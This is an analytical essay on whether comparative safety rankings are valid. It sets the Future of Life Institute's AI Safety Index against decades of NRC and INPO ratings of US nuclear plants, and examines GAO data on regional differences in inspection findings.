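# Validity of comparative safety rankings for nuclear plants, AI developers and other high-hazard organisations

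## What a safety ranking claims, and what would make it valid

A comparative safety ranking orders organisations that run dangerous technology from safest to least safe. It usually covers *high-hazard organisations*, whose failures are rare but can harm many people. The operator of a nuclear plant is the classic example, and the developer of a very capable AI model is a newer one. Regulators, industry bodies, insurers, journalists and campaign groups all have reasons to want such a ranking, but nobody can observe safety directly. An organisation that has never had a disaster may have been careful or just lucky.

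Some published safety scores imply much finer distinctions between organisations than others do. In June 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects US power reactors, had 91 of the 94 operating reactors in the best of its five categories and the other three in the second-best, according to *Nuclear Power* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI, published scores for nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, the scores ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, with no ties. Z.ai ranked fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87.

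The NRC's categories are *ratings*, which are scores or categories given to one organisation at a time against a stated standard. Any number of organisations can share the same rating. When the NRC puts a reactor in the top category, it asserts that every safety measure it tracks there stayed within the expected range and that routine inspection is enough. It does not say which of the 91 is safest. FLI also starts from ratings, but it prints them in descending order to two decimal places, which adds a *ranking*, an order of organisations from best to worst. A reader who accepts that order accepts eight further claims: that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI, that OpenAI is safer than Google DeepMind, and so on down to DeepSeek and Mistral.

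### Adequate, or safer than another

A relative judgement that one organisation is safer than another does not settle the absolute question of whether either is safe enough, or vice versa. A ranking would put one of the nine developers first even if all of them were reckless, and one of the 94 reactors last even if all of them were superb.

Absolute judgements depend on the assessor's standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses American reactors, and so does the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry organisation set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's standards of excellence go beyond the NRC's requirements, so a plant can satisfy the NRC and still fall short of INPO's standards.

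The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes both absolute and relative judgements in one table. Its reviewers used grading scales that describe absolute standards, and FLI takes the absence of any grade above C+ as a sign that even the leaders are far from adequate. FLI's website also says that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". A failing grade and a last place need different evidence. To fail Mistral, a reviewer needs a standard and good reason to think Mistral falls short of it. Ranking Mistral (0.33) below DeepSeek (0.47) is justified only if the reviewers measured both companies in the same way, and precisely enough for 0.14 of a grade point to be a meaningful difference.

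Outsiders can also turn absolute ratings into a ranking that the rater never made. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2024) published a table that numbers the NRC's categories from 1 to 5 and averages each reactor's placement from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023. The average for all reactors was 1.22. LaSalle County Unit 1 and Vogtle Unit 3 came out best, and Fort Calhoun worst. But Vogtle Unit 3 entered service only in 2023, while LaSalle had been running for the whole period. The table leaves out *exposure*, the amount of hazardous activity in which something could have gone wrong. For reactors the usual unit is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year. A clean record over less than one reactor-year is much weaker evidence than a clean record over 23, but both get the same average.

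### From evidence to a conclusion about risk

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a statement about safety. Educational testing has the most developed theory of validity, because examiners have long had to defend judging people from a few written answers. In *The Argument-Based Approach to Validation*, Kane (2013) asks anyone who relies on a score to write out every inference between the observed performance and the final decision, then check whether each is plausible. This method also suits safety rankings. A ranking needs separate support for each of its inferences, which run from evidence to indicators, from indicators to scores, from separate scores to a combined one, from combined scores to an order, and from the order to a conclusion about future risk.

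The organisation being assessed often supplies the evidence. Nuclear plants compile their own quarterly figures and send them to the NRC, although the agency also keeps resident inspectors at every plant. FLI has no inspectors and works mainly from public documents, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. If they are not, careful scoring cannot correct the resulting error.

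An *indicator* is something observable that stands for safety. An *outcome indicator* counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as a reactor's unplanned shutdowns. A *process indicator* records what an organisation does or promises to do to prevent harm, such as whether an AI developer has a whistleblowing policy. Both can mislead, since a plant can deteriorate for years before an outcome indicator changes, and a company can publish a promise it does not keep. FLI's reviewers thought something like the latter had happened at Meta, which had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Some indicators fit neither description neatly. FLI says its "Current Harms" domain covers demonstrated outcomes, but four of the domain's nine indicators are benchmarks, which are standardised tests of a model. Benchmarks give useful evidence of how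 a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request, but they do not measure harm that has happened.

Turning an indicator into a score takes either a fixed threshold or a person's judgement. The score's *reliability* is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater twice, give the same score to the same conduct. If one inspector calls a faulty pump trivial and another calls it serious, the plant's score depends on which inspector rated it. FLI lets its reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, and concedes that this freedom is in tension with consistency. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how closely the seven reviewers agreed. Agreement would not be enough to make the ranking valid, since raters can agree about something that has little to do with safety.

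The assessor then has to weight and combine several scores into one number, the *composite score*. The NRC produces a category instead of a number, but it still has to decide how much each problem counts. It grades problems by colour, from Green (very low safety significance) through White and Yellow to Red (high), and for years it treated two Whites in the same area of safety as equal to one Yellow. NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023) records that this equivalence had no documented technical basis. NRC staff declined to change the rule in 2003. They later examined it using a probabilistic risk assessment (a calculation of how likely different combinations of failures are to end in an accident) and a review of inspection reports, and concluded that three Whites came closer to one Yellow. The commissioners approved the new rule in December 2015. It moved a reactor with two Whites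 in one area from the third category to the second without any change at the plant.

FLI averages grades across the reviewers in each of six domains, then across the domains. A high grade in one domain can therefore offset a low grade in another, as Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps to offset its D+ for existential safety, meaning its preparation for extreme risks from future systems. The NRC does not allow this kind of offsetting. A single Red puts a reactor in at least the fourth category, however many Greens it has. Either rule might be defensible, but each depends on an assumption about whether good practice in one area makes up for danger in another, and that assumption needs evidence.

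Ranking organisations by composite score assumes *comparability*, meaning that a difference in score reflects a difference in safety and not in circumstances or measurement. FLI writes that Z.ai's rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment, since the company has not published a safety framework. Such a framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Part of the difference between Z.ai's score and that of a company elsewhere may therefore come from the law Z.ai operates under. That law may well matter for safety, but a score that reflects it is weaker evidence of how Z.ai would behave without it.

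The size of the gap between two scores also matters, because a small gap can depend on a single grade. Suppose five reviewers graded a domain and one had given Alibaba Cloud a D+ (1.3 points) instead of a D (1.0). The domain average would rise by 0.3/5, or 0.06, and the overall score by 0.06/6, or 0.01, which is the entire published gap between Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Letter grades also add cut-offs. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that stands for a C+, and FLI's report gives the company a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

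Using a ranking to draw conclusions about future risk requires *predictive validity*, the degree to which scores given now forecast later failures. The best-known American example of a rating that lacked it is Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio that was shut down for two years while its owner replaced a degraded reactor head and corrected other safety problems. The NRC estimated that the plant had come closer to a meltdown than any other American reactor since Three Mile Island. Yet at a public meeting in April 2002, the agency presented its assessment of the previous year, which ranked Davis-Besse among the top performers in the country (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2011).

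The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, concludes that a reliable system has to separate the best plants from the worst. But I think the NRC's failure at Davis-Besse was that it missed serious trouble by its own absolute standard, which it could have recognised without comparing the plant with others. This one case cannot show how often top ratings mislead. That would require comparing the later records of high-rated and low-rated plants, which is hard because serious accidents are so rare.

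### How good a score has to be

Some users need more of the steps in this chain than others. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors needs decent evidence and sensible thresholds, but not an exact ranking or a number for the chance of a meltdown. The NRC uses its categories mainly for this purpose. *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, explains that the agency uses the assessment to decide how strongly to respond, from extra inspections up to an order to shut a plant down. A score that is somewhat too harsh leads to an unnecessary inspection, which the plant pays for but which also produces better evidence. A score that is too lenient is more dangerous, because the plant gets only routine inspections and the problem may keep growing. So even for this use, how accurate the scores must be depends on which error the regulator is worried about.

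A ranking is not enough for an insurer to set a premium, because it shows neither how likely a loss is nor how large it would be. Suppose two operators could each cause a loss of $1 billion, one with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other of 1 in 1,000. Their expected losses are $100,000 and $1 million a year. If the second probability were 1 in 9,999 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the expected losses would differ by only about $10 a year. Scores with decimals do not provide this information either. Anthropic's 2.66 is about twice Meta's 1.32, but nothing in FLI's method implies that Meta is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe or that its catastrophe would cost twice as much.

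A score designed for another purpose may be a poor guide to which reactor is safer, even if it serves that purpose well. Credit agencies rate the companies that own American reactors, and one of their criteria is how often a plant runs at full power. But the rating concerns whether the whole company, including any gas or solar business it owns, will repay its debts. NRC officials told GAO that plant performance and inspection findings are better signs of safety trouble than financial information is.

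A customer choosing an AI supplier needs to know how a particular product will behave in a particular setting. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) presents FLI's results as raising questions about vendor governance. That seems fair, but FLI grades whole companies, and its indicators include military work and whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A hospital buying a transcription tool might care about those things, but it would care more about patient privacy and transcription errors, and a company with a higher overall grade could do worse on both.

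Telling the public who is safest is the most demanding use of a ranking, because it needs every step to hold, and headlines encourage this use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. A company's rank can change because its rivals changed or because the indicators did, and FLI had added two indicators since the previous edition. xAI's own grade also fell from D to F, so changes among its rivals were not the only reason it dropped, but a reader who saw only the ranks could not have known that.

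Measurement theorists disagree about whether validity should cover the use of a score as well as its meaning. In *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint code of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), validity concerns the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends that definition because it treats interpretation and use as a single idea. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that what a score means and whether anyone should act on it in a given way are incompatible concerns. I think Cizek's distinction is useful for safety rankings, even to someone who prefers Shepard's definition. Even if FLI is right that Mistral's published safety practices are the weakest of the nine, an insurer could still be wrong to price a policy on that ranking.

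## How nuclear plants in the United States have been rated

The NRC and INPO have both rated American nuclear plants since around 1980, mainly to decide which ones need more attention. The NRC began with the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) and since 2000 has used the Reactor Oversight Process, which sorts plants into five categories. INPO shares its ratings with the plants' owners but not with the public. Neither organisation presents its ratings as a ranking of plants from safest to least safe, although NRC staff tried to produce something close to one in the 1970s.

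### An early attempt to compare plants

In the mid-1970s, NRC inspectors assessed each plant separately, and the agency's regional offices largely decided which plants to inspect more. The Office of Inspection and Enforcement at headquarters wanted to compare *licensees*, the companies licensed to run reactors, nationally, and started work on this in early 1976. NRC's *Licensee Regulatory Performance Evaluation* (1979) collects the resulting papers, including a draft report from February 1977 and a proposal to the commissioners from October 1978. By then the office had tried three methods.

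One was statistical and used four measures: rule breaches found by inspectors, reportable events caused by staff or procedural errors, radioactive releases, and workers' radiation doses. For each measure, the office calculated how many standard deviations a reactor was from the average (its Z-score). If reactors averaged 10 rule breaches with a standard deviation of 4, for example, a reactor with 16 would score (16 − 10)/4, or 1.5. The office then added the four scores, using weights it chose by judgement.

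The 1977 draft also corrected for the number of hours inspectors spent on each reactor. Among pressurised-water reactors, every extra 100 hours of inspection came with about 1.1 more infractions (the middle of three grades of rule breach). If one reactor received 500 more hours than another, the office would therefore expect 5.5 more infractions there and would not count them against it. This is fair if inspection hours vary for reasons unrelated to safety. But the draft also describes sending more inspectors to poor performers as well-established NRC practice. Some of the extra hours were therefore probably a response to real problems, and correcting for them would have hidden part of the difference between good and bad plants.

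A contractor, Teknekron, instead read plants' event reports in detail, looking for problems that recurred or shared a cause. It hoped these patterns would identify weak management and even predict incidents, but it had tested the idea only on a few case studies using past data. The office also asked its own inspectors and regional managers to rate the sites they knew on a scale from "acceptable" to "exceptional", which left no way to call a site unacceptable. Inspectors often gave the same site significantly different ratings.

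In 1978 the office told the commissioners that the statistical scores and the survey "did not agree completely". Teknekron had studied too few plants to compare its results with either. The disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong. Inspectors may have seen things on site that never became a formal rule breach, but the office also worried that an inspector's most recent visit, or the personalities of a plant's representatives, could sway the ratings.

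In the 1977 paper, the office's staff described the work as an effort to rank licensees and compared it to quarterback rankings. In the 1978 paper, the office proposed only three broad groups: a majority, one that did better and one that did worse. It warned that neither the statistical method nor the data was precise enough to support a ranking, and that a plant in the bottom group was not less safe in any quantifiable sense. At best, the groups would be a "director of attention" that pointed the office to licensees worth a closer look.

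The office also saw a problem with any purely relative scheme, because some plants would always be in the bottom group, however good the industry became, and the NRC could keep demanding improvements forever. To avoid this, the office hoped to find a threshold above which it would take no special action.

The commissioners approved a two-year trial using data from 1978 and 1979. Staff developed the trial but never ran it because of the Three Mile Island accident (Stello, 1980, *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*).

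### SALP, and what "below average" meant

After the accident, the NRC revived the idea in a form that relied much more on judgement. Under the plan Stello described, a board for each plant would meet twice a year. Its members would be the inspectors and supervisors who covered the plant, including the inspector based there, and the plant's project manager at headquarters. They would consider rule breaches, event reports, the quality of management and the owner's attitude to safety, but would not analyse the rule breaches statistically. They would try to reach a consensus and would record any substantive dissent. The board would then recommend more, less or the same amount of inspection for each area of the plant's work.

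A group of senior managers would then review the results to check that the regions were judging plants consistently, and could recommend enforcement action or changes to a plant's licence. The NRC would send the evaluations to the owners, discuss them at annual meetings and put them in its public document rooms.

A recommendation to inspect a plant more does not imply that it is worse than any particular other plant. But comparative labels soon returned. NRC's *Region I SALP Board Assessment Criteria* (1981) records that one regional board, adapting to new guidance from headquarters, decided that its old category "Unsatisfactory" translated directly into the new category "Below Average". It did so even though "Unsatisfactory" is an absolute judgement and "Below Average" only compares a plant with the others.

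The new label soon became public when The New York Times obtained an unreleased NRC study, apparently the first national SALP results, which rated 15 of the country's 50 plants below average in complying with operating regulations. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US report cites flaws in nuclear power plants*, the study also found that no plant had problems serious enough to raise concern about its continued operation. The label therefore sounded like a warning even though the NRC considered all the plants safe enough to run.

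The commissioners changed the system in October 1981. *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Chilk, 1981), a memo from the NRC's secretary, sets out their instructions. Staff were to write criteria that did not depend on comparing a plant with the average, publish them so that owners knew how to get out of a bad category, and let owners comment before making an assessment final.

The commissioners thought that three categories would avoid the "adverse implications of ranking utilities". One was for plants that needed more attention from both the owner and the NRC, another was for plants where the balance of attention between the two was right, and the last was for plants whose owners did more than enough, so the NRC could do less.

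The commissioners let staff release their summary report only with a statement in bold on the cover, which endorsed the factual findings about individual plants but cautioned that the relative rankings did not necessarily represent current conditions, because staff had evaluated the plants over a long period. Some of the evidence was two years old. The commissioners also asked for annual assessments, which would deal with that problem, but the "below average" label would have been just as misleading with fresh data.

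### Scores that outsiders could rank

SALP ran for about two decades. In its later form, a board rated each plant 1 (superior), 2 (good) or 3 (acceptable) in several *functional areas*, or parts of the plant's work. In 1993 the NRC cut the number of areas from seven to four, restricted the boards to senior executives and told them to emphasise the most recent six months.

According to *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Taylor, 1996), NRC staff issued 44 assessment reports in the 1995 fiscal year. Seven sites, with 11 reactors, got a 1 in all four areas. The NRC then assessed them less often and planned to inspect them less. Six sites, with 10 reactors, got at least one 3, and the NRC increased inspection in the areas rated 3.

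The commissioners had wanted to avoid ranking utilities, but these scores made it easy. Anyone could average each plant's four scores, which gave one of nine possible results from 1.0 to 3.0, and put the plants in order. The NRC's *Historical Data Summary of the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*, updated periodically, listed the latest and earlier ratings of plants across the country.

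Plant owners complained about how outsiders used the scores. When the NRC asked for comments in 1995, it received 22 responses, 21 from licensees and one from the industry's trade association. Many wanted the NRC to drop the numbers because the public, investors and state officials misunderstood them. One licensee pointed out that people saw a plant with a 3 as a poor performer even though it was complying with NRC regulations. Another complained that outsiders read 1, 2 and 3 as good, fair and fail. Licensees had been making this argument for more than seven years, and each time the commissioners had decided that the benefits of scores outweighed the side effects.

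The licensees had an interest in getting rid of scores that could hurt them financially, and no state, campaign group or member of the public replied to the NRC's request. The responses are decent evidence that bad scores harmed licensees, but weaker evidence that outsiders misunderstood the scores. An investor might know that a 3 meant "acceptable" and still prefer a company whose plants got 1s.

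The more serious complaint was that the scores were too subjective. One licensee argued that the boards based grades on opinion and not on consistent criteria, and licensee managers told the NRC that they should be able to predict their own grades. Lochbaum (2014), a prominent critic of the industry, made a similar objection in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists. He wrote that SALP covered such broad areas over such long periods that it was easy to pick out a few examples to support a preconceived view. Since licensees and their critics usually want opposite things from the NRC, their agreement is stronger evidence of a problem than either complaint alone.

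SALP also had problems rating the worst plants. An NRC review found that it had no failing grade, and that each region the reviewers visited had its own way of rating plants that had shut down for poor performance.

Separately from SALP, the NRC's senior managers met periodically to discuss the plants that worried them most, and kept a "watch list" of those that needed especially close attention. The list identified a few plants at the bottom but did not rank the rest. Some licensees thought the meetings largely duplicated SALP and wanted the NRC to drop SALP.

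### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

The Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced SALP in spring 2000, uses fixed rules to turn evidence from performance indicators and inspections into a category. The NRC grades each plant's quarterly indicators against set thresholds, using four colours from Green to Red. When inspectors record a *finding*, a shortcoming in the plant's performance, the NRC gives it one of the same colours through the significance determination process.

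For many findings about reactor equipment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how much the problem increased the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than 1 in a million is rated Green, up to 1 in 100,000 is White, up to 1 in 10,000 is Yellow, and anything higher is Red. Each colour covers a wide range of risk, so one White finding can represent almost ten times as much added risk as another. The NRC uses separate criteria for other findings, such as those about emergency planning or security, because they don't translate naturally into a probability of core damage.

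The NRC sorts both kinds of evidence into seven *cornerstones* of safety, which belong to three larger areas:

- **Reactor safety** covers events that could start an accident, the systems that would limit one, the barriers that contain radioactive material, and emergency preparedness.
- **Radiation safety** covers the public and the workers.
- **Safeguards** covers security.

A table called the Action Matrix then assigns the plant to one of five columns, depending on how many White, Yellow and Red results it has and which areas of safety they are in.

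A hypothetical plant with one reactor starts with every result Green, which puts it in Column 1, and the NRC carries out only routine inspections. In the first quarter, inspectors find that poor maintenance has disabled an emergency diesel generator. The NRC grades the finding White, which moves the plant to Column 2. Under the October 2024 edition of the NRC manual, the owner must now analyse the cause, and the NRC makes an extra inspection to check the analysis. In the second quarter, the plant has so many unplanned shutdowns that the indicator for them turns White. The plant now has two Whites in the reactor safety area and stays in Column 2.

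In the third quarter, while both problems remain open, the plant gets a third White, this one for poor control of radioactive releases. It stays in Column 2 because the new White falls under radiation safety and the other two fall under reactor safety. If the third had concerned emergency preparedness, which is part of reactor safety, the plant would have moved to Column 3.

In the fourth quarter, inspectors find that an important cooling pump would not have worked in an accident, and the NRC grades the finding Yellow. A single Yellow is enough to move the plant to Column 3. The owner has to consider whether weaknesses in its safety culture contributed, and the NRC carries out a broader inspection, including its own check of how far the problems extend. If the Yellow stays open for more than five consecutive quarters alongside at least one White, the plant moves to Column 4.

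In Column 4, the NRC expects the owner to explain its plans to the commissioners and to have an outside team assess its safety culture. The plant stays there until the NRC has verified the improvements the owner promised, even if every original finding is closed. A single Red would have put the plant in Column 4 straight away. Column 5 is for unacceptable performance, and the NRC can respond by suspending or revoking the licence.

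The matrix removes most of the judgement from the last step, because anyone who knows the invented plant's colours can work out its column, whereas a SALP board could weigh the same record in several ways. Judgement still matters earlier, when inspectors decide what to record and the NRC decides what colour to give it. GAO found that owners pay for the extra inspections that problems trigger. The NRC sees this as an incentive to run plants well, but it also gives owners a reason to argue for Green when a finding is close to White.

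### What the columns leave out

The columns reflect how well the owner is running the plant now, which is different from how dangerous it is. Inspectors sometimes find an old design mistake that doesn't reflect badly on the plant's current programmes, and the NRC manual allows the regional office to propose leaving such a finding out of the assessment. This makes sense if the aim is to decide how closely to supervise the current managers. But a ranking of plants by risk should include the finding, because a design flaw could make an accident more likely whoever was responsible for it.

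The columns also don't reflect how many Green findings a plant has. A plant with 25 and a plant with two are both in Column 1 if they have nothing worse. If six findings in a year share the same underlying weakness in human performance or in how the plant identifies and fixes problems, the NRC records a theme. A theme that appears in three consecutive assessment letters becomes a formal issue, but this doesn't change the plant's column. NRC regions have differed in how many Green findings they record, which makes the counts a less reliable way to rank plants within Column 1.

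The manual lists informing the public among the objectives of the assessment, but not ranking plants. A plant in Column 3 has a worse recent record, by the NRC's standards, than a plant in Column 1, but two plants in the same column may be very different, as the results for 2025 show. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reported five reactors in Column 2. Hope Creek Unit 1 was there because its owner had not properly dealt with water getting into the oil system of an emergency diesel generator. Both reactors at Watts Bar were there because of a single problem, the site's failure to maintain its public address system. The problems at both sites matter, but they affect safety in very different ways.

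### Why almost every plant is at the top

The other 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in Column 1, so a ranking based on these results could separate very few plants. Of the 4,465 possible pairs of reactors, only 450 (90 × 5) were in different columns in 2025. For about 90% of pairs, the NRC's categories provide no basis for ranking one reactor above the other.

The top category used to be less crowded. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* counted how long each reactor spent in Column 1 over 56 quarters in the earlier years of the process. The average was 44 quarters, or 79% of the time, and seven reactors spent less than half the period there. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Issues Mid-Cycle Assessments* (2016) reported that 87 of 99 reactors were in the top category in the middle of 2016, with nine in the second and three lower down. Since then the share has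 risen further:

| Assessment | Reactors in Column 1 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 87 of 99 | 88% | Occupational Health & Safety |
| 2024, full year | 85 of 94 | 90% | Nuclear News |
| June 2025 | 91 of 94 | 97% | GAO |
| 2025, full year | 90 of 95 | 95% | Nuclear News |

A few reactors moving into or out of Column 1 can change the share by several percentage points within a year, so the differences between the last three rows mean little. The increase since the early years is large enough to need an explanation, but the 2015 rule change on multiple Whites can't be the reason, since even one White keeps a plant out of Column 1.

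Plants may have improved. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much less frequent and safety systems more reliable. Some of the worst plants may also have closed, or inspectors may now give fewer findings a colour worse than Green. The column totals are consistent with all of these explanations.

Some of the crowding comes from how the categories were designed. SALP reserved its best score for superior performance, and in 1995 only about one site in six got that score in every area (assuming that each report covered one site). Column 1 requires only that nothing is worse than Green. It was meant to include every plant that could be left to fix its own problems under routine inspection, so the NRC would hope to see nearly all plants there. A regulator that wanted to rank good plants would need a scale that distinguishes between them.

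### INPO's confidential ratings

INPO does have such a scale, because it measures plants against its own standards of excellence. It describes its methods in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO's teams visit each plant about every two years, alternating between large peer reviews, which follow World Association of Nuclear Operators rules, and smaller site visits.

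A peer review traditionally involves about 18 to 25 experts. INPO borrows many of them from other plants, and expected the industry to supply about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The reviewers look at operations, maintenance, engineering, training and other areas, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's data for signs of decline.

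On site visits, the team gives the plant an overall number from 1 to 5, where 1 is the best. INPO's department managers also assess 13 areas of the plant's work and forecast how each will do over the next six months. The owner's chief executive hears the results at a meeting at the end of the visit. The team often adds subjective comments, which INPO describes as "often intuitive", to warn about problems that haven't yet affected performance.

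INPO monitors weaker plants more closely and helps them recover. If an owner is unresponsive, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the owner's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO can suspend the owner's membership.

In its own work, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) compares plants using a chart that plots each plant's current performance against how well it is likely to sustain that performance. INPO uses the chart to see which plants pose the greatest risk to the industry, but it doesn't endorse using its ratings as a public ranking. Members must keep reports inside their own organisations and may use them only to improve their operations, not to gain a competitive advantage.

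In GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO officials argued that publishing results would make utilities less candid and more defensive. A utility facing public criticism might concentrate on meeting the legal requirements instead of aiming higher. INPO's reports also focused on where plants fell short of excellence, so outsiders could easily have mistaken possible improvements for dangers.

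This is plausible, especially since INPO depends on information that plants volunteer and on comments that are partly intuition. The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether the ratings are any good. INPO's six-month forecasts would be particularly useful for this, because someone could compare them with what happened. INPO can do that itself, but an independent researcher would need both the old forecasts and the later assessments.

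INPO's evaluations have never been completely secret. The NRC archive lists evaluations of more than a dozen plants from 1981 to 1983 among the documents covered by a response to a freedom-of-information request. NRC inspectors also have access to the reports. GAO found that since August 1990 the NRC had required its resident inspectors to read them and check whether they were broadly consistent with the NRC's own results. The inspectors could not take the reports away or base regulatory action on them.

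GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections at that time. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing similar work. INPO's evaluations could therefore affect how closely the NRC inspected plants without appearing in the NRC's ratings.

The ratings also reach an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers utilities for damage to their own plants and for the cost of replacement power. NEIL receives INPO's evaluation reports with its members' permission, and INPO says that NEIL reviews them for issues that could affect whether a member is insurable. That gives owners a financial reason to care about INPO's judgement, but it doesn't mean that premiums vary with the rating. An insurer could, for example, insist on a repair as a condition of cover while charging plants rated 2 and 3 the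 same premium. GAO found in 1991 that the companies insuring the industry's liability for harm to other people did not receive INPO's reports.

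## How inspectors and plant differences distort the comparison

A plant's record of findings depends partly on who inspects it. The NRC runs its inspections from four regional offices, and from 2000 to 2012 the average reactor in the West received 2.7 times as many minor findings as the average reactor in the Southeast. Anyone who ranks plants by their findings needs to know whether Western plants were worse or Western inspectors were stricter.

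### Why the West had more findings

GAO examined this in a September 2013 study that four senators had requested after the Fukushima accident. It split the NRC's findings for the 104 reactors operating at the end of 2012 into two groups. Lower-level findings were Green findings and violations of the mildest grade in the NRC's separate enforcement system. Serious findings were those rated White or worse and violations in the three higher grades. About 98% of all findings were lower-level.

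For each region, GAO counted the quarters that reactors spent under increased oversight between 2001 and 2012. Dividing these counts by 48 quarters per reactor gives the percentages in the table.

| | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Plants | 17 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Lower-level findings | 2,518 | 1,885 | 3,148 | 3,225 |
| Lower-level findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
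| Inspection hours per reactor | 21,600 | 16,100 | 21,100 | 18,900 |
| Time under increased oversight | 22% | 24% | 26% | 23% |
| Average years in operation | 33.9 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| Reactors in fleets | 62% | 94% | 71% | 24% |
| Serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

NRC officials gave GAO several explanations, including that some regions spend more hours inspecting and therefore find more. Inspectors spent about 17% more hours per reactor in the West than in the Southeast. But if findings rose in proportion to hours, matching the West's hours would raise the Southeast's figure only from 57.1 to about 67. The Northeast had the most hours per reactor but fewer findings than the Midwest or the West.

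Increased oversight was another possible explanation. A reactor outside the top column of the Action Matrix gets extra inspections, which could turn up extra findings. But reactors in the West and the Southeast spent almost the same share of their time under increased oversight. GAO added that the Southeast had more reactors under increased oversight than the West in 36 of the 48 quarters. This is weaker evidence, because the Southeast had 12 more reactors. Oversight could still be part of the explanation, because NRC officials said the hours for these extra inspections can vary by a factor of 75, and a count of quarters doesn't reflect that variation.

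Reactor age explains the regional differences poorly, although officials also suggested it because lower-level findings become more common as reactors get older. The West's reactors were about five years younger on average than the Southeast's. The average ages in the other three regions were within a year of each other, yet their findings per reactor ranged from 57.1 to 131.2.

GAO could not rule out fleet ownership as a reason for the regional differences in findings. It defined a fleet as reactors at two or more plants with the same owner or manager. According to NRC officials, these companies share resources between plants and often make all their plants fix a problem that inspectors found at one. The Southeast had the most fleet reactors and the fewest findings, and the West had the fewest fleet reactors and the most findings. The Midwest and Northeast fit this pattern less well, because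 the Midwest had more of both.

Fleet ownership may explain much of the gap between the West and the Southeast, but a rough calculation shows that something else also affected the Midwest. If fleet reactors averaged the same number of findings in every region, and independent reactors did too, then matching the totals for the Southeast and the West would require about 49 findings per fleet reactor and about 186 per independent one, almost four times as many. At those rates, the Northeast would have averaged 102 findings per reactor, close to the actual 96.8, but the Midwest would have averaged only 89, compared with an actual 131.2.

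With four regions, the effect of fleets is also hard to separate from the effect of inspectors. Only two of the Southeast's 33 reactors were outside fleets, and only five of the West's 21 were in fleets. Comparing fleet and independent plants within the Northeast or within the Midwest would be more informative, because the same regional office inspects both kinds.

GAO couldn't test whether Western plants were worse maintained, because NRC officials said the data were not readily available. Resident inspectors at one plant with many recent findings told GAO that its managers had put off maintenance for years to save money. Some of the regional gap could therefore reflect real differences between plants.

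### What to divide by

The size of the gap depends on the denominator. The West had 2.7 times as many lower-level findings per reactor as the Southeast, but only 2.2 times as many per plant, because Western plants had fewer reactors each. Per 1,000 inspection hours, the West had 8.1 findings and the Southeast 3.5, a ratio of 2.3.

Findings per reactor measures how many findings inspectors recorded against a typical reactor over the 13 years. It is the natural starting point for comparing reactors, but it assumes that inspectors looked equally hard everywhere. Findings per hour adjusts for inspection time, so it is better for comparing inspectors. It still can't separate strict inspectors from bad plants, since both produce more findings per hour.

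GAO reported a bigger gap than any of these, with more than 3.5 times as many findings "per 1,000 inspection hours per reactor" in the West as in the Southeast. It calculated this by dividing the West's 8.1 findings per 1,000 hours by its 21 reactors, and the Southeast's 3.5 by its 33.

The second division, by the number of reactors, is doubtful because the total hours already reflect that number. Two regions could have equally good plants and equally strict inspectors, who spend 20,000 hours on each reactor and record five findings per 1,000 hours. If one region has 10 reactors, its inspectors spend 200,000 hours and record 1,000 findings. If the other has 20 reactors, its inspectors spend 400,000 hours and record 2,000 findings. Both regions have 100 findings per reactor and five per 1,000 hours. Dividing the hourly rate by the number of reactors gives 0.5 for the smaller region and 0.25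 for the larger one, so the smaller region looks twice as bad only because it has half as many reactors.

GAO could have allowed for the number of reactors properly by dividing findings per reactor by hours per reactor. For the West, that is (3,225/21) ÷ (396,100/21). The 21s cancel, leaving 8.1 findings per 1,000 hours.

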